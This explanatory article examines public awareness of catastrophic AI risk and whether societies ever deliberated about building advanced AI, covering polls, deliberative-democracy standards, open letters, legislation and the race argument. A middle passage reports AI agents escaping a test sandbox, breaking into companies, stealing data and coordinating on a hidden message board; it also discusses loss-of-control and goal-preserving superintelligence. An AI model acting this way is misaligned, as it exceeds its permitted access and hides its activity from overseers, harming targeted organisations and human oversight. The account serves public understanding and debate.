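# Awareness of Catastrophic AI Risk and Whether Society Ever Deliberated About It

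## What it means to be aware of the risk and to deliberate about it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of a whole society or the world, such as mass death. Existential risk is a narrower term for the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2023, many AI researchers and the heads of several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have said publicly that advanced AI carries both risks. The companies have continued to build it. It is hard to establish how much the rest of society knows about the warning, or whether any society has deliberated about what to do, because the terms are used loosely. "Aware" can mean anything from vaguely remembering a headline to being firmly convinced, and "consultation" covers exercises that have very little in common.

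### What people fear

In the misuse scenario, an AI system follows the instructions of a user who wants to do harm. An opinion piece at the progressive news site Common Dreams gives an example from biology. Scientists used generative AI to design complete viral genomes, and sixteen of the designs produced working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses could help treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The worry is that better design tools, combined with automated laboratories and commercial DNA synthesis, might let a small group cause harm that once took the resources of a state.

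Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system, and it can happen without anyone intending it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described how it could come about when the best learning programs still played checkers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a factory owner who programs his plant for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped making bottles he couldn't sell. The owner could have switched the plant off at any time, but his instruction captured only part of what he wanted, and the plant ran too fast for him to notice the problem in time. Wiener warned that when a machine outpaces its owner, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

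The argument that AI could cause human extinction concerns superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. An essay in New Humanist reduces the case to two ideas. Misalignment means the system's goals differ from ours, as the bottle plant's did. Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer obstacles, and humans both use resources and get in the way.

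Critics dispute the step from a machine that escapes correction to one that kills everybody. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks challenged the best-known statement of that step, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) asked why a machine able to override its programming would keep its goals fixed, why several such machines would fight rather than cooperate, and why their values should be hostile to us at all. He thought it at least as plausible that they would revere their makers, as most religions revere a creator. Instrumental convergence answers the objection about hostility, since it requires only a goal that more resources would serve. Bostrom argues similarly that goals would stay fixed, because a system whose goal changes will stop working towards its present one and so has a reason to prevent the change.

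Some of the people who build these systems share the fear. New Humanist reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, puts the chance of things going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. Researchers call such a figure a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, though Amodei's wording is looser. In 2015 Sam Altman of OpenAI called superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but he has since sounded more hopeful. Part of the reason for the fear is that developers train their models instead of writing out the behaviour line by line, and cannot fully predict what they will get. They build them anyway, partly for the expected benefits in areas such as medicine and clean energy, and partly because they distrust their competitors. The New Humanist essay describes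 AI leaders who seem confident that their own superintelligence will save humanity and certain that a rival's will destroy it. Experts disagree about the danger, however. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, rated it below that of an asteroid strike.

### Five measures of awareness

Surveys of this risk ask about five different things, and reports of the results tend to call all of them awareness. A hypothetical respondent, Carol, illustrates how they differ. She drives a school bus and listens to the radio between runs.

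| Measure | Sample question | Carol's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Having heard | Have you heard or read the argument that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence? | Yes, on a phone-in |
| Unprompted awareness | What might cause human extinction? | Nuclear war, the climate, another pandemic |
| Prompted concern | How worried are you that AI could cause human extinction? | Somewhat worried |
| Probability | How likely is that, in per cent? | Maybe 10 |
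| Salience | Which issues will decide your vote? | Rent, hospitals, schools |

A pollster who asked Carol whether she had heard of the risk, or whether it worried her, would count her as aware. A pollster who waited for her to bring AI up, or who asked what would decide her vote, would not count her as aware. The two results are compatible. Her 10 per cent is the hardest of her answers to interpret. It may be a belief she would bet on, or she may have made it up on the spot as a polite way of saying "probably not, but who knows". A high probability also does not guarantee high salience. Carol may give the risk little thought because she believes she can do nothing about it, while someone who puts it at 1 per cent may rank it above everything else because of what is at stake. LeCun knows the arguments as well as anyone and would register as unconcerned, so low concern does not prove ignorance.

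Real respondents show the same gaps. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard University and matched the before and after answers of 89 people. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only 57 per cent put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40 per cent or more. How much respondents had already heard about the subject did not predict their estimates. These percentages cannot be generalised to the public, because the respondents had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares co-wrote both the book and the survey paper.

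The wording of that survey matters because other polls share it. The priority question places AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents could agree without putting AI ahead of rent or hospitals, so the question measures prompted agreement, not salience. The probability question told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The survey of AI researchers from which Kestin and Soares adapted it made no such assumption, and a person who expects governments to step in could honestly answer the two versions differently. The median answer before the talk fell in a band labelled "roughly a coin flip", which some people may have ticked to mean they had no idea.

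### Four tests of collective deliberation

A society could score highly on all five measures without ever deciding anything. Collective deliberation is a process in which a society's members, or a fair sample of them, weigh evidence and arguments on a shared choice before anyone makes it. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Robert Dahl held that a democratic process must include the adults subject to its decisions, give them an effective voice and an equal vote at the decisive stage, let them learn where their interests lie, and let them control the agenda. In *When the People Speak* (2009), James Fishkin set standards for the discussion itself, including accurate information, a balance of opposing arguments and a diversity of viewpoints. In *Why Deliberative Democracy?* (2004), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson described deliberation as citizens and their representatives giving one another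 reasons in order to reach a conclusion that binds everyone for now but stays open to challenge later. This work yields four tests for any claim that a society has deliberated about AI.

Whether society has deliberated depends partly on who took part. A vote of the whole electorate can count, as can a debate among elected representatives or a mini-public. In a mini-public, such as a citizens' assembly or deliberative poll, organisers draw a small group by lot to resemble the population, and the group hears evidence and discusses it. People who volunteer because they already care do not represent those who don't take part, however many volunteer.

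The Harvard event shows why it matters whether people were informed. A 13-minute talk was followed by about 35 minutes of conversation, in which the moderator, Greg Kestin, raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes of audience questions. Within that hour the median estimate rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. Of the fifteen people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered it. Opinions that move this far in an hour were not firmly held, and a poll taken beforehand would not have recorded a considered judgement. But the estimates also moved towards the view of the one invited speaker. A critic given the same 13 minutes might have moved the newcomers the other way, which is why Fishkin asks for balance as well as information.

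One test of deliberation is whether participants were free to choose not to build the technology, or to choose a moratorium, meaning an agreed or ordered temporary halt. This applies Dahl's criterion of control of the agenda to a technology. A forum that asks how to govern superintelligence, or how to share its benefits, has already assumed that it will be built.

Deliberation can end in a binding result, such as a law or a treaty in force, or in a report that a minister may ignore. According to New Humanist, the British and American governments' AI safety institutes could only make recommendations, and neither was created by an act of Parliament or Congress. In the same essay, New Humanist called for laws on AI to be reversible, for fear that emergency powers would outlast the emergency, and Gutmann and Thompson would agree that such laws should be reversible. But if the pessimists are right,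 a society that decided to build superintelligence could not reverse that decision, so the case for deliberating beforehand is stronger than for most technologies.

### How the warning reached the public

Newspapers were alarming their readers about "electronic brains" in the mid-1940s, before AI existed. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* quotes the prediction that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control". Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, stated the fear more carefully on BBC radio on 15 May 1951, in *Can digital computers think?* He said that if machines came to think better than people, then even if we could switch them off at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Few people heard him, since talks on that highbrow station usually drew about 90,000 listeners, according to Jones (2004) in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic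 Calculating Machines*, while popular programmes on the BBC's other services drew a few million. The only review Jones could find was by a critic who disliked the idea of a thinking machine because he thought it a misuse of words, not because it frightened him.

Wiener addressed scientists, first in a lecture in December 1959 and then in the journal *Science* the following May. He objected to the public's assumption that a machine must always remain subject to its maker, citing checkers programs that learned to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. The British mathematician Irving John Good went further in a paper that History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates to 1965. Good (1966) reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than us at all such activities could design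 better machines still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, if it proved "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good nevertheless began his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine soon.

For half a century, the idea of catastrophic AI risk appeared mostly in specialist writing and science fiction. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought it to a mass readership in 2014, with praise from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, found it clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature, while Wilks thought it closer to science fiction than to an analysis of AI. Bostrom warned of a system that cooperates until it is strong enough to strike, but the book did not present readers with a decision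 to make.

The open statements of 2023 came nearer to that. On 22 March, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they would not. It argued that choices about machines that might replace us "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures, but no pause followed. Its organiser, the physicist Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected the letter to halt executives, who could not stop because they were in a "race to the bottom". In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the single-sentence statement that the Harvard survey later borrowed for its priority question. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind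 and Anthropic signed it, alongside the prize-winning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Companies could sign this statement more easily than the pause letter because it named a danger without asking for any specific action.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories ranging from the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon to Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The number of signatories passed 15,000 on the first day, by the institute's own count, and had reached 134,015 by August 2026. The strength of the demand is open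 to interpretation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was neither a ban nor a moratorium in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, said that AI developers had never asked humanity for its consent and added, "We did", referring to a national poll in the United States. Neither the poll nor the petition meets the four tests. The statement does present not building superintelligence as an option, but its signatories were self-selected and it is not binding.

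In the summer of 2026, OpenAI set a large group of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) a hacking exercise in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to Common Dreams, the agents found unknown vulnerabilities, moved through the company's research network, reached the internet, broke into several companies and stole data from one of them, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody noticed at the time. The agents left one another messages about vulnerabilities and attack methods on a secret shared board, and some acted as managers and delegated tasks to the rest. Anthropic, Mistral and other developers have since acknowledged that their models also got out of supposedly secure test environments and gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

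Data theft is far less serious than mass death, and even on this alarmed account the agents were pursuing the objectives they had been given, by methods their creators had not anticipated. The incidents are therefore no evidence that a machine would set out to harm people, but they do support Wiener's point about the bottle factory, including the detail that the owner finds out late. They also made the danger concrete for some people whom the open letters had not moved. The Common Dreams piece is by a lifelong peace and social-justice campaigner who had understood the danger only "in the abstract" until the break-ins.

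## Four answers to whether society was ever asked

Warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe have been public for years, and AI companies have continued to develop the technology. People who accept both facts still disagree about whether the public has had a say, whether anyone owed it one, and whether public debate could steer AI development at all.

### Nobody asked us

Tristan Harris, a technology critic best known for his attacks on social media, said on a podcast that six people are "determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". Steven Boykey Sidley quoted him in a February 2026 column for the South African news site Daily Maverick. According to Harris, the heads of the top laboratories expect an 80 per cent chance of utopia and a 20 per cent chance that AI wipes everyone out, and they are willing to take that risk.

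Senator Bernie Sanders told a Washington forum in September 2026 that the public had "virtually no input into the AI revolution", Common Dreams reported. He blamed Congress under both parties and a handful of very rich people. The journalist Garrison Lovely goes further in his newsletter Obsolete: "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." He argues that a legitimate process would start by asking whether to build the technology at all. When companies consult people, they ask how to adjust the technology and remain free to ignore the answers, which Lovely calls dressed-up market research.

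Put in order, the complaint has five premises:

1. Building superintelligence exposes everybody to some chance of death or permanent disempowerment.
2. The people who build it know this.
3. Nobody can opt out.
4. It is wrong to expose people to a grave risk they cannot escape unless they have agreed to it, either one by one or through a process entitled to decide for them.
5. No such process has taken place.

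It follows that the builders wrong everyone else now, even if the machine later turns out to be harmless.

LeCun and other sceptics reject the first premise. Those who accept it don't need to rely on Harris's 20 per cent, a loose report of what unnamed executives say, because a much smaller chance of killing everyone would still be grave. Amodei's own published estimate was not strictly about extinction, and in November 2026 he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". He would admit to knowingly taking a risk but dispute its size.

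The third premise is that superintelligence differs from an ordinary product. Sidley himself raises the usual defence that companies build things, customers decide whether they are worth the price, and governments step in against poisons and child labour. Carol, the bus driver, can refuse to use a chatbot, but that doesn't protect her when somebody else's system escapes control.

Most of the difficulty is in the fourth premise. Few technologies have ever been put to a vote, and cars were not. If every risk required the consent of each person exposed to it, no one could drive on public roads. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a less demanding rule, under which we may expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but each of them also gets to drive, under traffic laws that elected bodies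 can change. AI companies can claim to offer the advantage, in the form of cures and economic growth. Fairness is harder for them to claim, because the people they expose neither set the terms nor impose any comparable risk in return. Societies also learned how to regulate cars from road deaths, and they could not learn from an extinction in the same way.

The question of consent also applies to a decision not to build AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and argues that forgoing AI would deprive humanity of such benefits. Patients who would have been saved by an AI-designed drug have not agreed to a moratorium either. The consent argument therefore gives a good reason to ask people, but does not establish what they should answer. Lovely's remark that the public would refuse is a separate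 claim that needs its own evidence.

Amodei partly agrees with his critics about who should decide. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that AI needed more regulation and that he and a few other company heads should not be in charge of its future. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he offered a plan to slow that race. Gabriela Ramos's *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* argues that firms that profit from a product should not be the only ones to decide how much risk a society accepts.

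### Ordinary politics is the deliberation

A defender of representative government would reject the fifth premise. Citizens rarely vote on technologies, but they elect representatives to weigh such matters and can vote them out afterwards. Joseph Schumpeter put this view bluntly in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), where he described voters as choosing between competing teams of leaders and leaving the issues to the winners.

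AI has already been through many of these processes. American state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in their last two sessions, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato opposes most restrictions on the industry but says local communities should decide on data centres, "including when they reject them". The European Parliament and the Council both voted for the EU's AI Act, which is why New Humanist says the law had consent and representation.

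The option of not building superintelligence has even reached Congress. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, along with a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quoted President Trump, who had told the UN General Assembly the day before the bill's launch, "We will only encourage superintelligence". A defender of ordinary politics can read these events as evidence that an elected president heard the warning and gave his answer, and that society did have the debate, even though Sanders was losing it.

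But a legislature that does nothing may have chosen not to act, or may never have considered the question. Sanders says Congress has not been paying attention. Senator Chris Van Hollen suspects the cause is an "implicit deal" in which technology investors funded Trump's return to office and received a free hand on AI in exchange. It is also hard to tell what voters decided, since AI ranked near the bottom of their concerns in the 2026 midterm elections.

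None of this fully refutes the defence. Lobbyists work on every issue, and voters rank most issues low. If lobbying money and voter inattention meant that a decision didn't count as deliberation, democracies would have deliberated about almost nothing, and AI would be no special case. Voters may also rank an issue low because they have judged that other things matter more.

This reply does not solve the problem that most of the people at risk have no vote in the countries where the leading companies operate. A Nigerian or a Peruvian would die in the same catastrophe as an Ohioan but has no representative in Washington or Beijing. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had this in mind when he told the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a few countries". By Dahl's standard, even an exemplary debate in Congress would leave out most of humanity.

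### Extinction is the wrong question

Another group thinks the complaint misunderstands the technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. In their account, a new method must first become a usable product, and organisations must then reorganise around it. They argue that people and institutions set the pace of both steps, however capable the model is, and that safety-critical fields move more slowly still. This leaves time to find faults and write rules for particular uses. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb and repair many kinds of harm, and they distrust attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few approved actors, because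 such attempts concentrate the power that people fear.

If they are right, a national debate on whether to permit superintelligence would be about the wrong thing. New Humanist reports a related argument from other critics, that talk of doomsday distracts from harms already here, such as lost jobs and environmental damage.

Public fear may also lead to bad law. The same essay describes the temptation to take shortcuts and settle matters in closed meetings when the danger seems too great for normal procedure. It credits the investor Peter Thiel as one of the first to warn that fear would produce too much regulation, and adds that he had invested in AI companies. From the American right, The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points to 2019, when OpenAI, where Amodei was research director, held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear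 of fake news, impersonation and spam. The article argues that the model now looks primitive and that civilisation has survived. It adds that large firms can absorb the cost of new rules more easily than their challengers, and that an international regime might import foreign limits on speech.

OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 in 2019 was about spam and forgery, and the fact that it didn't come true is little evidence about whether people could lose control of a far more capable system. The episode is a fair reason to ask for evidence with each new alarm, and by 2026 there was some. In the summer's break-ins, agents attacked organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei accepts that the damage was small, but he fears that a similar, more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. That is a forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that escapes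 from test environments are faults that ordinary security engineering is meant to fix.

A more basic problem with calling extinction the wrong question is that a society would have to weigh whether AI is a normal technology as part of its deliberation. Narayanan and Kapoor might well persuade a citizens' assembly that heard them alongside Hinton or Bengio, and it could conclude that rules for particular uses are enough. Their argument belongs in the deliberation and doesn't justify skipping it, unless merely raising the subject does harm. The case that it does depends on how people legislate when they are frightened.

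### Deliberation cannot keep up

The most discouraging answer is that the danger is real and the public deserves a say, but cannot have one in time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can easily change its course but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, money, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

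In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses the dilemma to explain his record. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or escape control, but not what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then would probably have burdened companies while missing the worst dangers. He also dismisses the pause that the 2023 open letter demanded. Nobody would have known what to do with the time, he argues, because studying those models for signs of deception would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Anthropic therefore backed laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures. By mid-2026 he judged the risks clear enough for regulation similar to that of aircraft, under which outside testers would examine each powerful model and the government could block its release.

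He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that almost everyone in Congress, in both parties, favours keeping advanced chips from China, "yet it doesn't happen", because so much money depends on the sales. If commercial interests can block a policy with that much support, a late decision to stop building AI would face far worse odds.

Amodei also thinks that systems he likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre could be a year or two away, while Congress can take several years to act. If his dates are right, the period between when it is too early to legislate and when it is too late is shorter than the time it takes to pass a law.

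People who want a public decision anyway have two replies. The first is that some choices don't need a detailed forecast. Legislators in 2023 could not have specified a good test for dangerous models, but they could have discussed what chance of catastrophe was tolerable, or who should have the power to halt development. Collingridge himself recommended keeping a technology easy to correct while its effects were unknown. For a system that might permanently escape correction, that advice is a reason to decide early, even with poor information. The second reply is that the companies set the speed. Amodei now wants to slow down, partly to give the "necessary public deliberations" more time, so he concedes that the interval can be lengthened. Karpf makes the same point about the industry as a whole, since regulation changes what the market rewards.

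Another doubt is whether the public is competent to decide, since few voters or legislators could read a safety evaluation. Kris Rose (2026) answers in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that the public should set values and priorities, and experts should work out how to carry them out. The Sanders–Casar bill divides the work in the same way. As Sanders and Casar summarize it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Congress would decide that no one may build superintelligence, and an agency with scientific advisers would monitor the most capable models for dangerous abilities.

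The division is less clean than Rose suggests. How much risk to accept is a question of values, but people will answer it differently if the risk is 1 per cent than if it is 20, and experts cannot tell them which figure to use. The competence problem also applies to experts. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a given model might become. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports their conclusion that approving models one at a time would give companies a safety endorsement they had not earned. If they are right, lay people may be able to judge a flat prohibition more easily than specialists could run a licensing scheme.

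### Rivals will not wait

Politicians use the race argument most. The argument is that if a country deliberates carefully and decides to stop, its rivals will continue, so the world will get superintelligence anyway, on the rivals' terms, and the careful country will have given up its influence for nothing. Trump's version is that "whoever wins AI wins", as the blogger Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

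Amodei told Patel that two powers with equally strong AI might each be able to destroy everything, as with nuclear weapons, but that the standoff might be less stable. Deterrence works when both sides know that war would ruin them. If each believes it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, war becomes much more likely. He also feared that an authoritarian government could use AI to make itself almost impossible to remove. He expected the great powers to negotiate rules at some point and wanted democracies to have the stronger bargaining position when they did, but he did not want the leading power simply to take charge of the world.

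In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang argue that the AI race is a stag hunt, although people usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau, hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them keep their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects the others to desert. The two games differ in how a country ranks two of the four outcomes, as these illustrative scores show.

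| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races while its rival slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows down while its rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing scores higher whether the rival slows down (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1), so trust doesn't affect which choice is better. In the stag hunt, the better choice depends on the probability *p* that the rival slows down. Slowing down has an expected score of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and racing has 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better whenever *p* is above one half. If a shared slowdown is worth 10 instead of 4 because it averts a disaster, slowing down is better whenever *p* is above one eighth.

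A government's beliefs about the danger therefore determine which game it is in. A leader who thinks the winner of the race might die along with the loser will rank a shared slowdown first. Trump has called the dangers a hoax, and a leader who believes that will rank racing ahead alone first. In Landemore and Tang's version of the race argument, awareness of the risk among the leaders of two governments turns one game into the other, though the argument is often used to claim that public awareness cannot matter.

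Belief would not be enough unless each side could also see that the other was keeping its word. Landemore and Tang think that outside evaluators working inside the companies could provide part of the proof, but not while the companies hire them and set the thresholds. They propose a citizens' assembly representing all of humanity, independent of both laboratories and governments, as a witness that each side could trust. This is a strange remedy for a dispute between two states, since an assembly chosen by lot cannot make either obey. The early signs were also poor. Alberto reports that China's Global Times attacked Amodei's call to slow down as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

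Others reply that the United States has room to slow down alone for a while. Amodei now accepts a mild form of this view. He would pair a slower pace with chip controls and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he now says the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei allows. He also asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would not, China was never the decisive objection. Amodei's other reasons for opposing a halt are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and the public could weigh both without considering China.

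### Amodei and Lovely on democratic control

Shortly before Thanksgiving 2026, Axios reported that executives outside Anthropic were objecting to a view it called common inside the company, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. The report mentioned an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, about a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to give up their free will to AI. He said a constant theme of his essays was that legitimate democratic processes must govern the technology.

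Lovely answered in public with five questions. Would the American public choose to build a technology designed to replace its labour? Would the public in any country choose to? Would any public approve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, if a citizens' assembly or a referendum on the scale of Brexit could decide? Is the industry compatible with democracy, given that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has called capital-intensive AI anti-democratic? Does Amodei disavow the slide? Amodei had not replied when Lovely published the exchange.

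Lovely bases his argument on a comparison of Amodei's statements. In the Patel interview, Amodei considered letting representative governments contribute to Claude's constitution, the document of principles Anthropic uses to train the model, but said, "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow." In September he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". The same month he told CBS that some form of joint oversight by democratic governments might be the right direction, but would be "the work of years". Lovely concludes that Amodei treats democratic control as something nice to add later, even though Amodei expects the decisive technology within a year or so.

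The quotation about legislatures is accurate, but its meaning is narrower in context. Amodei was discussing what he called a crazy idea, a law requiring every company's AI constitution to open with the same section, and he thought it was too rigid as well as too slow. Earlier in the conversation, he asked for much more safety legislation and for lawmakers to act very fast once the risks were clearer. His later proposals would let a government block a model that failed its tests, which is much more power than a say in how people use it.

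Lovely's main objection still holds after the correction. A power to block unsafe models assumes that companies will keep trying to build more capable ones, and Amodei has already rejected the alternative. In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Charlie Bullock, policy director at the think tank LawAI, doubts even the offer of regulation. He said the one federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent.

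The weak point in Lovely's argument is his confidence about the result. Voters would answer differently if the ballot described AI as a machine for replacing workers than if it described AI as a cure for cancer, and neither question would be fair. Sidley, who wants a vote, admits he has no idea what to put on the ballot.

### Facts that bear on the dispute

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much risk one person may impose on another, which no survey will settle. Much of the rest depends on facts that can be checked. If most people have barely heard the warning, it is hard to treat their representatives' silence as a considered public judgement. If they know it well and still put rent and hospitals first, the defenders of ordinary politics have a better case. Researchers' beliefs matter too, because a warning that only a few company heads took seriously would be a poor reason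 to hold a national debate. Legislators' knowledge also matters, since they can hardly have weighed a danger that nobody explained to them.

Public forums on AI can test both Lovely's prediction and Rose's optimism if organisers present informed participants with the option of not building it. The record of elections, laws and summits should show whether governments rejected a halt for stated reasons or never considered one, and whether rivals have agreed on anything. If societies also let older technologies such as nuclear power and genetic engineering go ahead without a public decision, the grievance about AI is really about how they treat technology in general. A single case in which people stopped in time, despite ignorance and competition, would show that a society can overcome the obstacles described in the Collingridge dilemma and the race argument.

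## What the public knows and fears

In late September 2026, 73 per cent of American adults said they were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That summer, 34 per cent of a smaller American sample had named AI as a possible cause of human extinction without being prompted. In early June, 6 per cent of registered voters put AI among their two top issues. The three polls measured prompted concern, unprompted awareness and salience, respectively. All three are needed to judge whether voters who say little about AI have weighed the danger or never thought about it.

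### Who thinks of AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, has asked Americans the same open question since December 2022. Respondents list three events, from most to least probable, that they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The researchers count respondents as aware if they list AI, "robots" or "computers", but "technology" does not count. Because the question includes no suggested answers, respondents can't agree with one out of politeness.

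| Wave | Named AI | 95% range | Change since the previous wave, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 4–10% | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 8–16% | 5, give or take 5 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 11–19% | 3, give or take 5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 19–29% | 9, give or take 6 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | 29–39% | 10, give or take 7 |

The ranges assume 300 respondents in every wave, the sample size the Observatory gives. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 0.34 and *n* at 300, the margin is 5.4 points. A comparison of two waves carries the sampling error of both, so the margin on the difference is 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*), or 7.2 points for the latest rise. Awareness therefore probably grew between December 2025 and the summer, by between 3 and 17 points. The Observatory suspects that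 the growth has also sped up, but these samples are too small to show whether it has. The increase over the whole series, 27 points with a margin of 6, is far too large to be chance.

Those margins cover only random sampling error. The Observatory recruits through Prolific, a website that pays its members to answer surveys and do research tasks, and accepts only adults who are fluent in English. These members may know more about AI than other people do, and a larger sample from the same site would not correct for that. A constant bias would not affect the trend, but members may also have seen more tasks about AI as the technology spread, which would exaggerate the trend. Otto, who wrote up the December 2025 wave, noticed that some people had not taken every question seriously and that some answers were contradictory. Otto considered the rise meaningful, but did not think the 24 per cent was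 very meaningful by itself.

Respondents who don't name AI may still have heard of the danger, because the question allows only three answers and older threats tend to fill them. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the polling company YouGov asked 1,128 American adult citizens in August 2025 to choose up to three possible causes of extinction from a list. Of these, 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic. The number of answers allowed also affects the results. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities let 2,444 American adults pick only the most likely cause, and an estimated 4 per cent picked AI, fewer than picked an asteroid. That month, 12 per cent of the Observatory's sample, from the same website, named AI as one of three causes.

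### Concern when the question names extinction

Many more people express concern when a question mentions AI. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, 46 per cent in all. YouGov noted at the time that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

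YouGov has repeated the question, which makes it one of the few sources on how opinion has changed. Our World in Data warns that most AI surveys capture a single moment and that comparable long-run data are rare. By 20 November 2023, 43 per cent of 1,989 respondents were concerned (YouGov, 2023). In late November and early December 2024, the figure was 36 per cent of 1,110 adults, MarketingProfs reported. It rose again during 2025, according to YouGov.

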